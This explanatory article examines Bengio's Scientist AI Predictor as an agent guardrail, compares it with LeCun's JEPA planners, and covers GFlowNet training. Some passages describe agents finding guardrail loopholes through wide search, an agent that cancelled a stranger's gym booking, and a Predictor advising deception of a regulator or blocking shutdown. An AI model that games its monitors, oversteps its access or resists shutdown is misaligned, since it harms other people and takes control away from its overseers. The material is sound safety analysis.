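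He gave no formula, but a simple version would be

choose the action a with the highest Q(G | c, do(a)), among those with Q(H | c, do(a)) < τ

where Q is the Predictor, c is the context, G is the user's goal, H is the harmful event and τ is the highest acceptable risk. Bengio calls the threshold a normative choice, which society should make according to the kind of harm.

A scaffold could apply this rule to a Predictor whose weights never change. Bengio wants to go further and train one network both to propose actions and to estimate their harm. It would learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next, or of events that no agent caused, whereas much reinforcement learning relies on new experience from the system in training. Bengio compares his method to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world responds to actions and uses that knowledge to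 choose among them. This brings his method close to LeCun's programme, where DINO-WM learned the effects of actions from recordings of mostly random movements.

### Three ways past a hand

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a tray, and a person's hand is resting on the table between them. The harmful event is that the arm injures the hand, and the threshold is 1%. The Predictor gives these invented estimates for three paths:

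| Path | Chance of success | Chance of harm | Chance of success without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 95% | 6% | 89% |
| Over the hand | 85% | 0.8% | 84% |
| The long way round | 70% | 0.1% | 70% |

The scaffold first queries the Predictor for the probability that each path gets the cup onto the tray, then for the probability that each injures the hand. It rejects the straight path because a 6% chance of injury is above the threshold. The path over the hand has the better chance of success of the two that remain, so the scaffold sends it to the arm. The scaffold then adds the new camera observations to the context and repeats the queries.

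The last column shows why the threshold has to be separate. It gives the probability that both goals are met, assuming success and harm are independent. A scaffold that maximised only this number would send the arm straight across, because the higher chance of success outweighs the 6% risk of injury.

If all three paths had failed the check, the scaffold would have needed a safe alternative. An arm at rest can stay where it is, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop. Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail for actions needs a cautious default, whereas one for answers can usually withhold them.

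### The same choice made by a JEPA planner

Given a photograph of the cup on the tray, V-JEPA 2-AC would compare the three paths by their energy. The straight path gets the cup closest to the tray in the time allowed, so the energies might be 1.2 for straight across, 1.9 for over the hand and 3.1 for the long way round. The planner would choose the straight path.

| Step | Agent built on the Predictor | V-JEPA 2-AC |
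|---|---|---|
| State the goal | A sentence | A photograph |
| Propose actions | Scaffold or trained policy | Random draws, narrowed over several rounds |
| Predict | Probability that a statement is true | Representation of a future image |
| Score | Chance of reaching the goal | Distance from the photograph |
| Check for harm | Separate question and threshold | None |
| Act | Best action that passes | Average of the best candidates |
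| Afterwards | Observe and ask again | Observe and plan again |

The two procedures differ mainly in the harm check, which LeCun's 2022 design would supply as a guardrail term in the cost. If that term were 10 times the probability of injury, the total costs would be 1.8, 1.98 and 3.11, and the planner would still go straight across. At 20 times, they would be 2.4, 2.06 and 3.12, and it would go over the hand. A weighted guardrail therefore protects the hand only if the designer chooses a large enough weight. A hard constraint, which LeCun's 2026 post describes, would work like the Predictor's threshold.

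Averaging also makes it harder to add a harm check to V-JEPA 2-AC. A path to the left of the hand and a path to the right may both be safe, but their average goes through the hand. The check would have to cover the final movement the planner sends to the arm, as well as the candidates it considered.

People can describe the harm to the Predictor in words, whereas a JEPA planner would need another component to recognise an injured hand in a predicted representation. However, the JEPA planner has fine-grained knowledge of movement that a system that learned mainly from text would probably lack.

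### Ten bad plans in ten thousand

An occasional error in the harm estimates may not matter much with three candidate plans, but it matters a great deal with thousands, for example if the check wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000 and the errors are independent.

| Harmful plans considered | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
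| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A search of this size is not unusual. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner makes 8,000 predictions to choose a single movement.

The risk from the ten harmful plans that pass the check depends on how well they appear to work. Suppose the search also finds 100 harmless plans, and 95 of them pass. An agent that chose among the 105 passing plans at random would do harm about 10% of the time. But agents choose the plan with the best chance of success, and harmful shortcuts often succeed because they ignore other people's interests. If the ten harmful plans had a 99% chance of success and the harmless ones at most 90%, the agent would choose a harmful plan every time, even though the check catches 99.9% of harmful plans.

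This is over-optimisation, in which a search for plans that score well also finds plans whose scores are wrong. Wu and colleagues' sobriety measure tests world models for the same weakness. The table may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the agent comes across the errors by chance. In the interview, Bengio compared a clever policy to somebody writing jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to break its rules. A separately trained policy that could see which actions the guardrail had rejected might learn where the loopholes were.

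The same pressure applies to the definition of harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding harm. But an agent searches for actions that the guardrail will pass, so gaps in the definition matter more.

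*AI Safety* describes a case in which an ordinary task led to such a gap. An Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the top of the list. The man immediately asked it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. A guardrail that checked only for injury or theft would have allowed the action.

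The 2025 paper suggests two ways to handle such gaps. The guardrail can block any action that would break a safety rule under any plausible reading of it. It can also reject requests whose premises are contradictory or extremely unlikely, because a capable system given a demanding request and a conflicting safety rule may look for a strained reading that satisfies both.

### Confidence intervals and joint training

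Bengio accepts that neural networks will always make mistakes and says a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless" for the guardrail. He offers two ways to avoid that contest.

One option is to have the network estimate how reliable its own probabilities are. In the example with the hand, the estimated risk of going over it was 0.8%. If the confidence interval ran from 0.2% to 2%, a cautious scaffold would use the upper end and reject that path. The longer path around the hand, with an interval from 0.05% to 0.3%, would still pass. The arm would then take the longer path, with a 70% chance of success instead of 85%, because the risk estimate for going over the hand was too uncertain.

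This helps with errors to which the network assigns high uncertainty. To keep the chance that any of the 10,000 harmful plans passes below 1%, the error rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in a million, so the intervals would have to catch 99.9% of the plans that the check had wrongly passed. The errors most likely to survive are those to which the network assigns low uncertainty, and a wide search will find them if they exist. Bengio says his mathematical guarantees don't depend on the intervals, which only improve the odds.

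He also proposes training the policy and the guardrail together, as parts of one network. Developers who control both can stop training from pushing the policy towards actions whose harm the guardrail can't judge reliably. This removes an important cause of over-optimisation, because training would no longer reward the policy for finding the guardrail's mistakes.

Joint training doesn't remove mistakes that both parts share. If the network had never learned that a certain cleaning fluid gives off toxic fumes, the policy could propose using it and the guardrail could approve it with a narrow interval, even without any deception. The protection also depends on continuing to use the trained policy. Someone who obtained the network could replace the policy with a scaffold that searched far more widely than the policy did in training.

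LawZero's first planned products would not have this protection, because they are meant to monitor agents trained by other companies. Those agents may be far from fully adversarial, especially if they have never seen the guardrail's decisions. The 2025 paper nonetheless requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Bengio told Wiblin that the guardrail could use less computing power than the agent, because it specialises in predicting harm.

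He also said that the mathematics behind the Predictor could show that the agent has only an exponentially small chance of achieving a goal that is both harmful and difficult. Theorem 5.26, however, bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and it has no term for the number of plans a scaffold evaluates. A proof for the agent would need such a term or a limit on how much the scaffold can search.

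### Predicted harm as a check on today's agents

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with ordinary language models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). A model proposed an action, and a second call to the same model predicted the consequences. If the predicted consequences were bad enough, the software blocked the action and asked for another, which went through the same check. The table compares agents with and without the check on digital office and household tasks.

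| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Confirmed safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four models safer on digital tasks, but on household tasks it clearly helped only Gemini. It also made the models process about six times as much text on digital tasks and three times as much on household tasks.

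Some of the improvement may have had little to do with foresight. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, safety sometimes still improved, perhaps because any objection made the model reconsider. Overall accuracy was also misleading, because most actions were harmless and a model could be right most of the time while missing many of the dangerous ones. Safety predictions also became considerably worse further into the future.

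A Predictor trained to give honest probabilities might miss fewer dangers. But even with predictions verified in a sandbox, agents broke safety rules later in the task, so checking each action separately doesn't guarantee that the whole sequence is safe.

### When move ratings become moves

The LessWrong user raymond d, who raised the chess objection, argued that labelling a move-rating classifier's outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" would make it an agent, although the model itself had not changed. On this view, calling a system non-agentic is not very informative, because nearly any system can be described as only classifying or predicting.

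This is right about what the complete system can do. If a network accurately estimates White's chance of winning after each legal move, adding one line of code that plays the highest-rated move produces a strong player. It would be just as hard to beat whether the preference for winning was in the network or in that line of code.

Where the goal is stored matters to anyone who wants to control the system. Here it is in the scaffold, where people can read, change or delete it. Changing "highest" to "lowest" would produce a player that tries to lose, with the same network and the same ratings. If training had instead put a preference for winning into the network's weights, nobody could remove it by editing a line, and people might not know it was there.

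The two kinds of system also behave differently. Suppose the operators announce that they will play the lowest-rated move. A system with the goal of making White win would start giving good moves low ratings, while a system that only estimates White's chances after each move would give the same ratings as before, because what people plan to do with the ratings doesn't change the position on the board. The exception is a question whose answer affects the outcome being predicted, which the July paper handles with explicit rules in the scaffold.

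A visible goal can still be dangerous. If a scaffold queries the Predictor for the action that would most increase a company's profits, the correct answer might be to deceive a regulator or prevent anyone from switching the system off. The Predictor could give this answer without having goals of its own, and the scaffold would act on it unless the guardrail blocked it. The 2025 paper acknowledges that asking for plans could bring back such instrumental goals, the intermediate aims that help with almost any task, even in a system that never had a reward. The danger can also come from the person who sets the goal. Bengio told Wiblin that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself", and that this would be just as dangerous as an accidental loss of control.

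### What it took to turn language models into agents

Language models have already been turned into agents this way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that even a model trained only to predict text can pursue a goal with the right scaffold, which puts the goal in the input so that the model continues with what a person with that goal would probably have written. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes current agents as fixed language models connected to a general-purpose computer by software called a harness.

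The harness alone didn't make models good agents. Wiblin recalled in the interview that a year or two earlier, models with enormous knowledge had struggled to navigate a web page, and that developers had to give them a lot of extra training to make them useful. He asked whether a Scientist AI would struggle in the same way. Bengio pointed to its training on records of actions and their consequences, which could include what happened when an agent clicked a particular button.

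The work needed to turn the Predictor into an agent depends on how capable the agent has to be. A crude agent could use the trained Predictor unchanged, with only a scaffold and some tools added. Bengio's version would reuse the method, but it would need records of actions, a modified training process and about as much computing power as the leading models. He said that LawZero couldn't afford this alone, and that it might take "more years than months".

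A better Predictor would improve both the agent and the guardrail, but the agent might not become safer. If the guardrail's error rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 while faster computers let the scaffold consider 100,000 harmful plans instead of 10,000, ten would still be expected to pass.

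## GFlowNets: an inference method that also trains agents

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, samples objects in proportion to a given score. The score can measure how well a theory fits the data or how much reward an answer receives. Early work used GFlowNets to design molecules by adding one building block at a time. In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed using them to sample theories about the world. A month later, a paper co-written by Bengio used a GFlowNet objective to train language models with rewards.

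### Why Scientist AI needs a sampler

The posterior probability of a theory is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Calculating the posterior exactly requires dividing that product by the sum of the products for every possible theory, and there are far too many theories to add up. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of methods, avoids the sum by moving repeatedly from one theory to a similar one. It can be slow, and it can stay among similar theories without reaching a very different one that fits just as well. With a GFlowNet, most of the computation happens during training. The network then generates each new theory quickly, piece by piece, and a well-trained one produces each theory with a frequency close to its posterior probability.

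A method that looked only for the best theory would make the forecasts overconfident. In the lake example, it would return the fertiliser theory every time and forecast a 60% chance that the fish would die. A sampler would return the less alarming heat theory a fifth of the time, and its average forecast would be the correct 50%. The difference matters most when the less likely theory predicts a disaster.

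Another advantage of GFlowNets, according to the 2025 paper, is that their training error reaches zero only when the sampler matches its target exactly. The network can generate as many candidate theories as the available computing power allows, so the amount of real-world data does not limit how closely it can approximate the posterior.

The paper cautions that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories about particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading language models. A GFlowNet can also miss a good theory that it has never generated. The paper compares this to trying to find every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter that measures only the height of the spot where one stands. It suggests giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate, so that it at least considers those.

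### Three objects with scores 1, 2 and 5

Suppose a GFlowNet has to produce objects A, B and C, whose scores are 1, 2 and 5. The scores add up to 8, so it should produce them with probabilities 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8. The network can look up the score of any object it makes, but it isn't given the total. To build an object, it first goes left or right. If it goes left, it then chooses A or B, and if it goes right, it gets C.

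The trajectory balance condition, which must hold for every complete path, is

Z · P_F(path) = R(x) · P_B(path)

Z is the network's estimate of the total score. P_F is the probability that the network follows the path, found by multiplying the probabilities of the choices along it. R(x) is the score of the finished object x. P_B is the share of x's probability assigned to this path, which is 1 when only one path leads to x.

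The condition holds here if Z is 8 and the network goes left with probability 3/8 and then chooses A with probability 1/3 or B with probability 2/3. For A, the left side of the equation is 8 × 3/8 × 1/3 = 1, which equals A's score. For B it is 8 × 3/8 × 2/3 = 2, and for C it is 8 × 5/8 = 5, which also match their scores.

Training reduces the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

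L = [ln(Z · P_F(path) / (R(x) · P_B(path)))]²

Suppose Z is already 8 but the network makes each choice with 50-50 odds. The left side for A is then 8 × 1/4 = 2, twice its score, so the error is 0.48 and training makes A less likely. B has no error yet, but the left side for C is 4, which is too low, so training makes C more likely.

The condition applies to a path no matter where it came from, so a GFlowNet can train on objects produced by an older version of the network, another program or people. This is called off-policy learning. It would allow a GFlowNet to learn from a published theory that it would never have generated itself.

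### The same problem as reinforcement learning

Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy to obtain the highest average reward. In this example, that policy would produce C every time. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's choices are. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the score and the bonus has a weight of 1, the best policy is the one that a GFlowNet learns:

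| Policy | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.77 | 1.10 | 1.87 |
| A 1/8, B 1/4, C 5/8 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 2.08 |

The highest possible total is ln 8, or 2.08.

Researchers had known since 2021 that the two problems match when each object has only one path. When an object has several, the entropy bonus makes the policy produce it too often. Suppose the network can also reach B by going right. Each path gets a weight equal to the score at its end, so B counts twice. The weights are 1 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, and the policy produces B 40% of the time instead of 25%. The distortion could be much larger for theories. The arrows in a ten-arrow causal diagram can be drawn in about 3.6 million orders. Without a correction, a sampler that added one arrow at a time would produce this diagram about 3.6 million times as often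 as an equally probable diagram with one arrow, even though the prior is supposed to favour simple theories.

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, removed this bias by adding a reward of ln P_B along the way. If B's two paths each have a P_B of 1/2, each gets a weight of 2 × 1/2 = 1. B's total weight is 2 again, and the correct probabilities return. They proved that the best policy for the corrected rewards is exactly the GFlowNet's policy, under these conditions:

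- The objects are discrete, and the network builds them in a finite number of steps without returning to an earlier state.
- Each action has a certain result.
- The designers fix P_B in advance.
- Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.
- The entropy bonus has a weight of 1.

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, including Bengio, 2024) extends the result to scores given in parts while an object is being built. It also proves that trajectory balance is equivalent to Path Consistency Learning, an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm, once the rewards include the correction.

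Their version allows other weights for the entropy bonus, provided the correction uses the same weight. A weight of α makes the policy sample in proportion to the score raised to the power 1/α. With a weight of 1/2, the scores 1, 2 and 5 become 1, 4 and 25, and the policy produces C 83% of the time. As the weight approaches zero, the policy approaches one that always produces C. The 2025 Scientist AI paper notes that changing this weight, or "temperature", along with other methods, can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimisation machines.

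These proofs don't make GFlowNets equivalent to reinforcement learning in general, because they concern an objective with an entropy term. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) points out that this objective differs from that of standard reinforcement learning, and finds a separate connection to the standard kind by evaluating a policy that acts at random.

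The equivalence has already helped inference. Tiapkin and colleagues trained GFlowNets with Munchausen DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm developed for agents. On artificial grids with P_B fixed, it learned the target distribution faster than trajectory balance and two other GFlowNet objectives. In a molecule-design task with about 10¹⁶ possible states, it found more distinct groups of high-scoring molecules than any of the three.

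### Trajectory balance with a reward for the answer

Language models write text from left to right, so each text has only one path. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes the possible texts as a tree in which each branch adds a token (a word or part of a word). Training therefore needs no correction for multiple paths, and a language model can serve as the GFlowNet's policy without changes to its architecture.

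Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, used this to build a reinforcement-learning system called TBA. The model learns to give answer y to question x with probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(y, x) / β)

where π_ref is the model before this training, r is the reward and β controls how strongly the reward counts. The formula has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence.

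In most reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes answers, stops while training updates it, and then writes more. In Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA), some processors generate answers and add them to a shared store while another trains the model on answers from the store. This works because trajectory balance can train the model on answers that an older version of it wrote.

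Bartoldson and colleagues tested TBA on school mathematics problems, summarising Reddit posts, and red-teaming, in which one model searches for prompts that make another produce toxic text. On the mathematics problems, TBA trained nearly 50 times as fast as VinePPO, the only baseline with comparable accuracy. It was also 1.5 times as fast as asynchronous DPO, a faster baseline, and 1.8% more accurate. On summaries, TBA's output won 86% of comparisons scored by an automatic judge. PPO, a standard reward-maximising method, had the same win rate, and two other methods had slightly lower ones.

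In red-teaming, TBA was about seven times faster than an earlier GFlowNet method but used more hardware. With Llama models, it finished 6.6 times faster on eight processors than the earlier method did on one, so it used slightly more computing in total. Its prompts were somewhat more varied, and 98% of them were toxic, compared with 100% for the earlier method.

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied trajectory balance to long chains of reasoning. They argued that reward-maximising methods settle on one way of solving a problem and neglect others that also work. REINFORCE++, GRPO and PPO are all reward-maximising methods. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for models with 32 and 7 billion parameters, and results on two programming benchmarks for a different 7-billion-parameter model.

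| Method | Mathematics, 32B | Mathematics, 7B | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.7% | 23.0% | 30.7% | 887 |
| REINFORCE++ | 27.1% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 1208 |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 32.5% | 32.8% | 1314 |
| PPO | 43.3% | 32.0% | 35.1% | 1403 |
| FlowRL | 48.4% | 35.6% | 37.4% | 1549 |

FlowRL had the best average scores, though not the best score on every benchmark. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the smaller FlowRL model scored 54.5%, while REINFORCE++ scored 66.7%. A language model that judged the variety of solutions gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score.

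Part of FlowRL's success came from importance sampling, a technique also used in PPO that adjusts the weight of each answer when the model has changed since writing it. Without it, FlowRL's average for the smaller model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below all three reward-maximising methods. TBA also depended on fresh data. On the summarisation task, it won 82% of comparisons when half the training answers were recent and 67% when 40% were. In theory, trajectory balance can learn from any source, but these systems did much better with answers close to what the current model would write. Giving a GFlowNet human theories that it wouldn't have found by itself may therefore work less well than planned.

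### What changed in 2026

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that FlowRL became unstable in larger models and traced the problem to Z, the estimate of the total score. FlowRL estimated Z for each question with a small network that started from random weights and had only a few hundred training steps to catch up with a language model already trained on trillions of words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the small network's output with random noise, average accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the learned estimate. In FlowRL's training logs, the updates exploded in 55 of 421 steps.

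GFlowRL calculates Z by averaging over the group of answers the model has just written to the same question. TBA had already used a similar average. Liu and colleagues also limit the influence of extreme answers. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, 144 points above a FlowRL model of the same size. The method remained stable in a model with 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed. In red-teaming, its attacks succeeded on average 82.5% and 79.5% of the time on two collections of harmful requests, beating the best earlier method that spreads an attack over several messages.

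Other researchers are developing the objective itself. *PowerFlow* (2026) uses trajectory balance to train a language model to match a chosen distribution of answers. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) proposes a family of related losses for GFlowNets, other generative models and language models. One improvement could therefore help both inference and reward-driven training.

The evidence is much stronger for reasoning than for acting. Solving a mathematics problem requires only one answer, whereas an agent has to act, observe the result and act again. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) studies agents that do simulated household tasks and online shopping. It compares its method with five reinforcement-learning baselines, including PPO and GRPO, none of which uses a GFlowNet objective. Still, better reasoning would help an agent, and automated red-teaming already rewards a model for its effect on another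 system.

Bengio is the only author of *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (TBA) who also co-wrote either the 2025 or the July 2026 paper on Scientist AI. But TBA builds directly on a 2024 method by Hu, Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, for training language models with GFlowNet objectives, and the 2025 Scientist AI paper cites the same method as a way to generate explanations. The 2025 paper also cites earlier work on GFlowNets by Dinghuai Zhang, a co-author of FlowRL. Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research also co-wrote FlowRL and later developed GFlowRL.

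### A score for fit and a score for effects

The equivalence means that a GFlowNet that writes theories for Scientist AI is a reinforcement-learning agent in the mathematical sense, with a policy, actions and rewards. Its actions are steps such as adding an arrow to a causal diagram, and its reward depends on how simple the theory is and how well it fits existing records. Nothing that happens to the lake afterwards can change that reward, so the training gives the network no reason to prefer live fish to dead ones.

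Now suppose a GFlowNet writes public warnings about the lake, and the score is the fall in fertiliser sales after each warning appears. The loss is the same, but the network learns to write whatever changes farmers' behaviour, whether or not it is true. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction in their July 2026 paper. Consequence-invariant training excludes forms of reinforcement learning whose rewards create a preference about the future state of the world, but not every method that could be called reinforcement learning.

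The language-model experiments fall at different points between these two cases. A reward for the correct answer to a mathematics problem depends on a fixed fact. A reward for a summary depends on a learned model of what people prefer, so it can favour pleasing text over accurate text. In red-teaming, the reward depends directly on how another model reacts. Trajectory balance worked in all three settings, so any protection against goals has to come from the score rather than the algorithm.

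Even a score based on fixed data can be wrong. According to the 2025 paper, the inference machine may have to estimate how probable the data are under each theory, because the exact calculation takes too much computation. A sampler trained on those estimates could favour theories whose estimates are too high, much as a planner finds plans whose predicted cost is too low. This could make the forecasts wrong without giving the network a goal.

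Sampling in proportion to a score could also make an agent somewhat safer. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, an agent that always chose the plan most likely to succeed picked one of the ten harmful plans every time, because each had a 99% chance of success. If the 95 harmless plans each had a 90% chance, an agent that sampled in proportion to the chance of success would pick a harmful plan only about 10% of the time. Language-model training usually magnifies the differences between scores much more. If the agent sampled in proportion to exp(15r), where r is the chance of success, it would pick a harmful plan 29% of the time.

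### The 2026 Predictor and the JEPA planners

The safety argument in the July 2026 paper doesn't depend on GFlowNets, because it requires only a training objective that reaches zero only at the exact posterior. A footnote to this requirement cites a 2022 system by Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation, and the 2025 paper lists that system among its examples of GFlowNet research. GFlowNets therefore remain a candidate for training the Predictor or the Explainer, which proposes the hidden statements. Such training would use the network's own samples, but it wouldn't break the rule against learning from consequences as long as the samples stayed inside the training process and the system scored them only against the prior and the fixed data.

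GFlowRL partly addresses the concern about scale in the 2025 paper by showing that a GFlowNet objective can train a very large network. However, it started from an existing language model, whereas the Predictor has to start from random weights. GFlowRL's main improvement may also help the Predictor less, because it fixed a mismatch between a new network and one that had already learned a great deal. None of these studies used the improved objectives to sample scientific theories, so their benefit to Scientist AI is still untested.

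None of the planning methods described earlier for LeCun's programme use GFlowNets. V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel search with the cross-entropy method. LeWAM proposes actions by flow matching, which has a similar name to GFlowNets but learns from recorded actions instead of a score. The systems that have benefited from GFlowNet objectives are language models.

The mathematics would suit a JEPA planner, though. Deleu and colleagues write their target as exp(−E(x)/α), where E is an energy, and a JEPA planner already assigns an energy to every plan. A GFlowNet could sample a path to the left of a person's hand or one to the right, whereas the cross-entropy method might average the two and produce a path through the hand. The equivalence proved by Tiapkin and colleagues covers only discrete choices, so the robot's movements would first have to be divided into discrete steps, or the method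 extended to continuous movements. Training the sampler would also take time, so it would be worthwhile only if the robot had to plan for many similar situations.

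## Whether a joint-embedding model could serve as a Scientist AI's world model

The exponential that would let a GFlowNet sample plans from a JEPA's energies can also turn energies into probabilities, which a Scientist AI needs from its world model. Given a scene in which a car approaches a fork, a JEPA outputs a representation of the next scene, and the distance from that representation to any proposed scene is an energy. The Predictor would instead take the statement "The car turns left" and output a probability, such as 0.7. To do the Predictor's work for the physical world, a JEPA would have to assign probabilities to statements and cover the effects of actions as well as which events usually follow others.

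### Why LeCun prefers energies and Bengio needs probabilities

LeCun has argued for using energies for about twenty years. The tutorial *Energy-Based Models* (LeCun, 2006) calls the "partition function problem" one of the two big problems of machine learning. A probabilistic model divides by the partition function, a sum over all possible answers, so that their probabilities add up to 1. In LeCun's words, "There are too many bad answers!", and a probabilistic model has to make every one of them improbable.

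Dawid and LeCun add that decisions rarely need the full set of probabilities. A driving system, for example, only has to score the right action better than the others. Designers who give up probabilities can also choose more freely how to measure distance and train the model. Another objection is that maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a probabilistic model, gives infinite probability density to every training example and none to anything else when taken to its limit. This objection doesn't apply to Bengio's approach because, as Dawid and LeCun note, a Bayesian prior prevents the problem.

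They also list two disadvantages of using energies instead of probabilities. Uncertainty becomes harder to interpret, and separately trained models are hard to combine because each has its own arbitrary units of energy.

Scientist AI needs common units because its guardrail compares estimates of harm and the system averages probabilities from several explanations. Bengio and colleagues also define honesty through the posterior, so an honest answer depends only on the prior, the type of model and the data, not on the answer's possible effects. If the model produced an energy in arbitrary units, the same question would have many equally acceptable answers, with no way to tell which one an honest system should give.

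### Three energies and two sets of probabilities

The usual conversion is the Gibbs-Boltzmann distribution from physics:

P(y | x) = exp(−β · F(x, y)) / Σ exp(−β · F(x, y′))

F(x, y) is the energy of outcome y in situation x, and the sum runs over every possible outcome y′. The number β, called the inverse temperature, controls how quickly probability falls as energy rises.

Suppose a model assigns energies of 1, 2 and 4 to three outcomes at the fork. With β = 1, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to 0.521. Dividing each by the total gives the probabilities in the third column.

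| Outcome | Energy | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 1 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Turns right | 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Hits the barrier | 4 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The order is the same in both columns, so a system that only has to pick the most plausible outcome can ignore β. But a guardrail that blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of collision would block this case at β = 1 and allow it at β = 2. The energies alone do not determine which value of β is right.

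Choosing β correctly may not be enough either. If the designers had squared the energies, the values would be 1, 4 and 16, in the same order as before. At β = 1, the probabilities would be about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0000003, and no value of β produces those probabilities from the original energies.

Engineers could estimate β from records. If cars in similar situations had turned left about 7.4 times as often as right, β = 2 would fit. But the formula would then predict a collision in about two cases per thousand, and a few hundred records would be too few to test that prediction well. Records are scarcest for rare harms, which are the most important ones for a guardrail to predict.

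### Adding up every possible future

Adding three exponentials is easy, and a language model adds one for every word in its vocabulary each time it writes a word. Dawid and LeCun give the next frame of a video and the next hundred words of a text as cases where the sum is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 sequences of a hundred words. V-JEPA 2 represents a frame with about 360,000 numbers, so even if each could take only two values, the sum would have about 10^108,000 terms. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that the total also changes whenever training updates the model's parameters, so calculating it once would not be enough.

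This supports LeCun's case against assigning probabilities to whole frames, but the Predictor's output is much simpler. A statement is either true or false, so its two probabilities are easy to normalise. The intractable sum in Bengio's design is over the theories or hidden statements that could explain the data, and he accepts an approximation to it. LeCun avoids the intractable sum over frames by giving up probabilities.

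### JEPAs that predict a distribution

A model can also avoid the sum by assuming a simple shape for the distribution. Minimising squared error amounts to placing a bell curve of fixed width around each prediction, and the total under a bell curve has a known formula. Under this interpretation, an ordinary JEPA assigns the same uncertainty to every prediction. A bell curve also has only one peak, and at the fork that peak might lie between the two roads.

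LeCun's 2022 design handled the fork with the latent variable z, which stands for whatever the context leaves open. According to Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, the JEPAs before theirs mostly put a fixed marker in its place, which shows where the missing part is but not what it might contain. Their own model predicts hidden parts of photographs and draws z at random. (They call it S-JEPA, a name it shares with the unrelated planning method in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*.) Its loss is

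L = ‖s_y − g(s_x, z)‖² + λ · KL(q ‖ p)

Here s_x and s_y represent the visible and hidden parts of the picture, and g is the predictor. Two small networks each output a bell curve for z. One receives both parts and outputs q, from which z is drawn during training. The other receives only the visible part and outputs p. The KL term measures how far q is from p, and λ is its weight. As in LeCun's design, the penalty limits how much information about the hidden part z can carry. After training, the hidden part is unavailable, so the model draws z from p, and each draw gives a different prediction.

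Giakoumoglou and colleagues used a separate decoder to turn such predictions into images. The images varied about four times as much where the hidden content was ambiguous as in areas such as sky or grass. The change didn't make the encoder worse. A simple classifier on its output recognised ImageNet photographs with 78.3% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the earlier deterministic model of the same size.

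The uncertainty estimates were less impressive. The researchers drew 50 predictions for each small patch and compared the spread of those predictions with the error. The rank correlation was 0.33 across patches from all the images, but averaged only 0.16 within a single image. The spread therefore helps identify difficult patches but doesn't reliably show where in an image the model is wrong.

They also tested calibration, which is whether a model's uncertainty estimates match how often it is wrong. The predictions were too close together, which made the model overconfident. Rescaling the spread by a single number cut the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.07. Like β, that number had to come from outside the trained model. The test used patches of photographs, so it gives no direct evidence about forecasts or statements.

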